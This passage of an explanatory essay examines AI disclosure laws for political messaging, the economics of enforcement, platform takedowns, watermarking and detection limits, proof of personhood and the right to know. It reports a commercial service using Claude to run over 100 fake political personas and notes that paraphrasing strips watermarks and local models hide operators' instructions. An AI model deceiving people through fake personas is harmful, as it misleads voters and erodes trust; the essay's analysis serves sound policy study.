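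The regulation has made advertising harder for honest campaigns. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta called its requirements unworkable. Parties and covert operators can still post on these platforms for free, but nobody can buy a properly labelled political advertisement there. The regulation also bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote, but a foreign intelligence agency that places its material through fake local accounts does not identify itself as the sponsor.

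### Why covert operators do not comply

An operator who cares only about money and influence will disclose if the expected fine is larger than what he would lose by disclosing. The expected fine is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty.

Suppose a company that breaks the disclosure rules has a 1 in 50 chance of being fined. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million under Article 50, so its expected fine could be as high as €6 million. Its customers might also object to being deceived. A small firm that runs fake accounts for clients and has a turnover of €200,000 faces a fine of at most €6,000, because the lower of the two limits applies to small companies. Its expected fine is no more than €120, while labelling the accounts honestly might put it out of business.

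The chance of a fine is lower still for operators in countries that will not cooperate, such as Russia. Article 50 applies to deployers abroad who expect people in the EU to see their output, but a European regulator cannot inspect an office in Moscow. EU sanctions on John Mark Dougan did not end the wider operation behind DC Weekly. Collecting a fine can be difficult even within a country, as it was for the American regulators who fined Kramer $6 million.

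Well-known companies produce most AI text, so a labelling law can raise *c*, the share of messages that carry the disclosure, close to 1 overall while leaving it near zero among covert operators.

### What exposes covert operators

The covert operators in earlier sections were all exposed without a label. A borrowed telephone number exposed Kramer, internet records exposed DC Weekly, and the Zurich researchers admitted what they had done.

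Unlike ordinary readers, platforms can see login times, network addresses and which accounts act together. In early 2025 Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and two Instagram accounts that targeted people in Romania. Many posed as locals, posted about sport and travel, and commented on posts by politicians and news outlets. Meta did not have to decide whether an AI or a person had written the comments, because coordinated fake accounts break its rules either way.

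An operator who wants a model to write propaganda usually has to tell it what the propaganda should achieve, so the AI company can see a purpose that is hidden from readers and platforms. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams and cyberattacks as well as influence operations.

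These figures count only the operations that the companies found and chose to publish, so a rising total could mean more propaganda or better detection. Operators can also avoid the AI companies by running a freely available model on their own machines, as Dougan reportedly did. The platform may still catch the accounts, but no AI company can read the operators' instructions to the model.

### The limits of detecting AI text

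If operators won't label their text, someone else could try to recognise it as AI-written. One method is to look for a watermark that the model's developer added. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a version in which a secret key divides the possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the division changes from word to word. The model picks favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

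The watermark works well on articles but badly on short comments. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words. If watermarked text contains 65%, a 20-word comment would have 13 favoured words instead of 10, and about 13% of unmarked comments would have at least that many by chance. A 200-word article would have 130 instead of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. Rewriting the text with another model can remove the watermark, and an operator who runs his own model doesn't have to add one.

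The other method looks for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, without relying on a mark. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Detectors have improved a lot since. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium-length and long passages. Garina reports that the EU's code still does not treat this kind of detection as reliable enough.

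When covert AI comments are rare, deleting everything a detector flags can remove more human comments than AI ones, even if the detector is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments come from covert AI accounts. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the human comments would flag 80 AI comments and 99 human ones. Even correctly detecting AI-written text would not distinguish "Anna" from a real nurse who had asked a chatbot for help.

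### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood lets someone show that a real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, describes how this could work. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before and gives them one digital credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. The website allows one account per credential, and different websites cannot link their records of the same person.

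This would make a fake crowd more expensive. If an operator had to rent each credential from a real person for a hypothetical €20 a month, a thousand accounts would cost €20,000 a month instead of almost nothing. That would be too expensive for many spammers but probably not for a state. An operator could also get several credentials per person if a website accepted more than one issuer.

The checks also create problems. World, the best-known scheme, scans people's irises to make sure they haven't signed up twice. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data. A government-issued credential might deter people who want to criticise that government, even if the cryptography protects them.

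### The right to know

People can support identity disclosure even if it does not reduce persuasion. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, in a statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). On this view, hiding AI's involvement wrongs people even when it does not change their opinions.

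The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a rule of this kind in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016). The name comes from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's rule would require designers to make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system", and would require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money and wanted severe penalties for people who make them or pass them on.

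The comparison with money shows how deception can do harm without persuading anyone. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note may still spend it, but once forgeries are common, shopkeepers have to suspect every customer. Similarly, people who have argued with too many disguised bots may stop believing that strangers online are real. Labeling honest chatbots does little to prevent this, because unlabeled bots cause the suspicion.

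A duty to disclose also gives prosecutors a simpler case. They would not have to prove that a message was false or changed anybody's vote, only that it came from an AI that did not identify itself. This advantage depends on how lawmakers write the rule. California's law loses most of it by requiring proof of intent, and the EU's editorial exception allows disputes over how carefully someone reviewed a text. Prosecutors also have to find the operator first.

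Enforcing disclosure laws can harm human users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to early drafts of California's law that would have made platforms investigate and remove suspected bots. It feared that anonymous users would have to reveal their identities to prove they were human. Lawmakers dropped this requirement. That protected anonymous speech but left the law with few means of finding offenders.

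Disclosure can also help people decide whether to have a conversation. Experiments on chatbots mostly miss this effect because they measure people who have already agreed to talk. Suppose a campaign's chatbot writes to 1,000 people, and the 500 who reply each move 12 points toward the campaign's position, an average of 6 points across all 1,000. If an AI notice leads 200 of those 500 not to reply, and the other 300 still move 12 points, the average falls to 3.6 points and the campaign loses 40% of its influence. The benefit would be smaller for chatbots like ChatGPT, which people open because they want to talk to an AI.

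People may also want something from a conversation that an AI cannot give. A Reddit user who spends an evening describing a painful experience to a bot posing as a trauma counsellor gives up time and privacy for what she thinks is another person's attention. People who argue about politics online often hope to change the other side's mind, but a disguised bot may have no mind to change. Both would have good reason to be angry if they found out, whether or not the conversation had affected their views.

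If people have a right to know whether an AI wrote a message, a label succeeds when they end up knowing. The labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested succeeded by this standard. They changed who readers thought had written the message, as Stanford HAI points out, though they did little to make it less persuasive.
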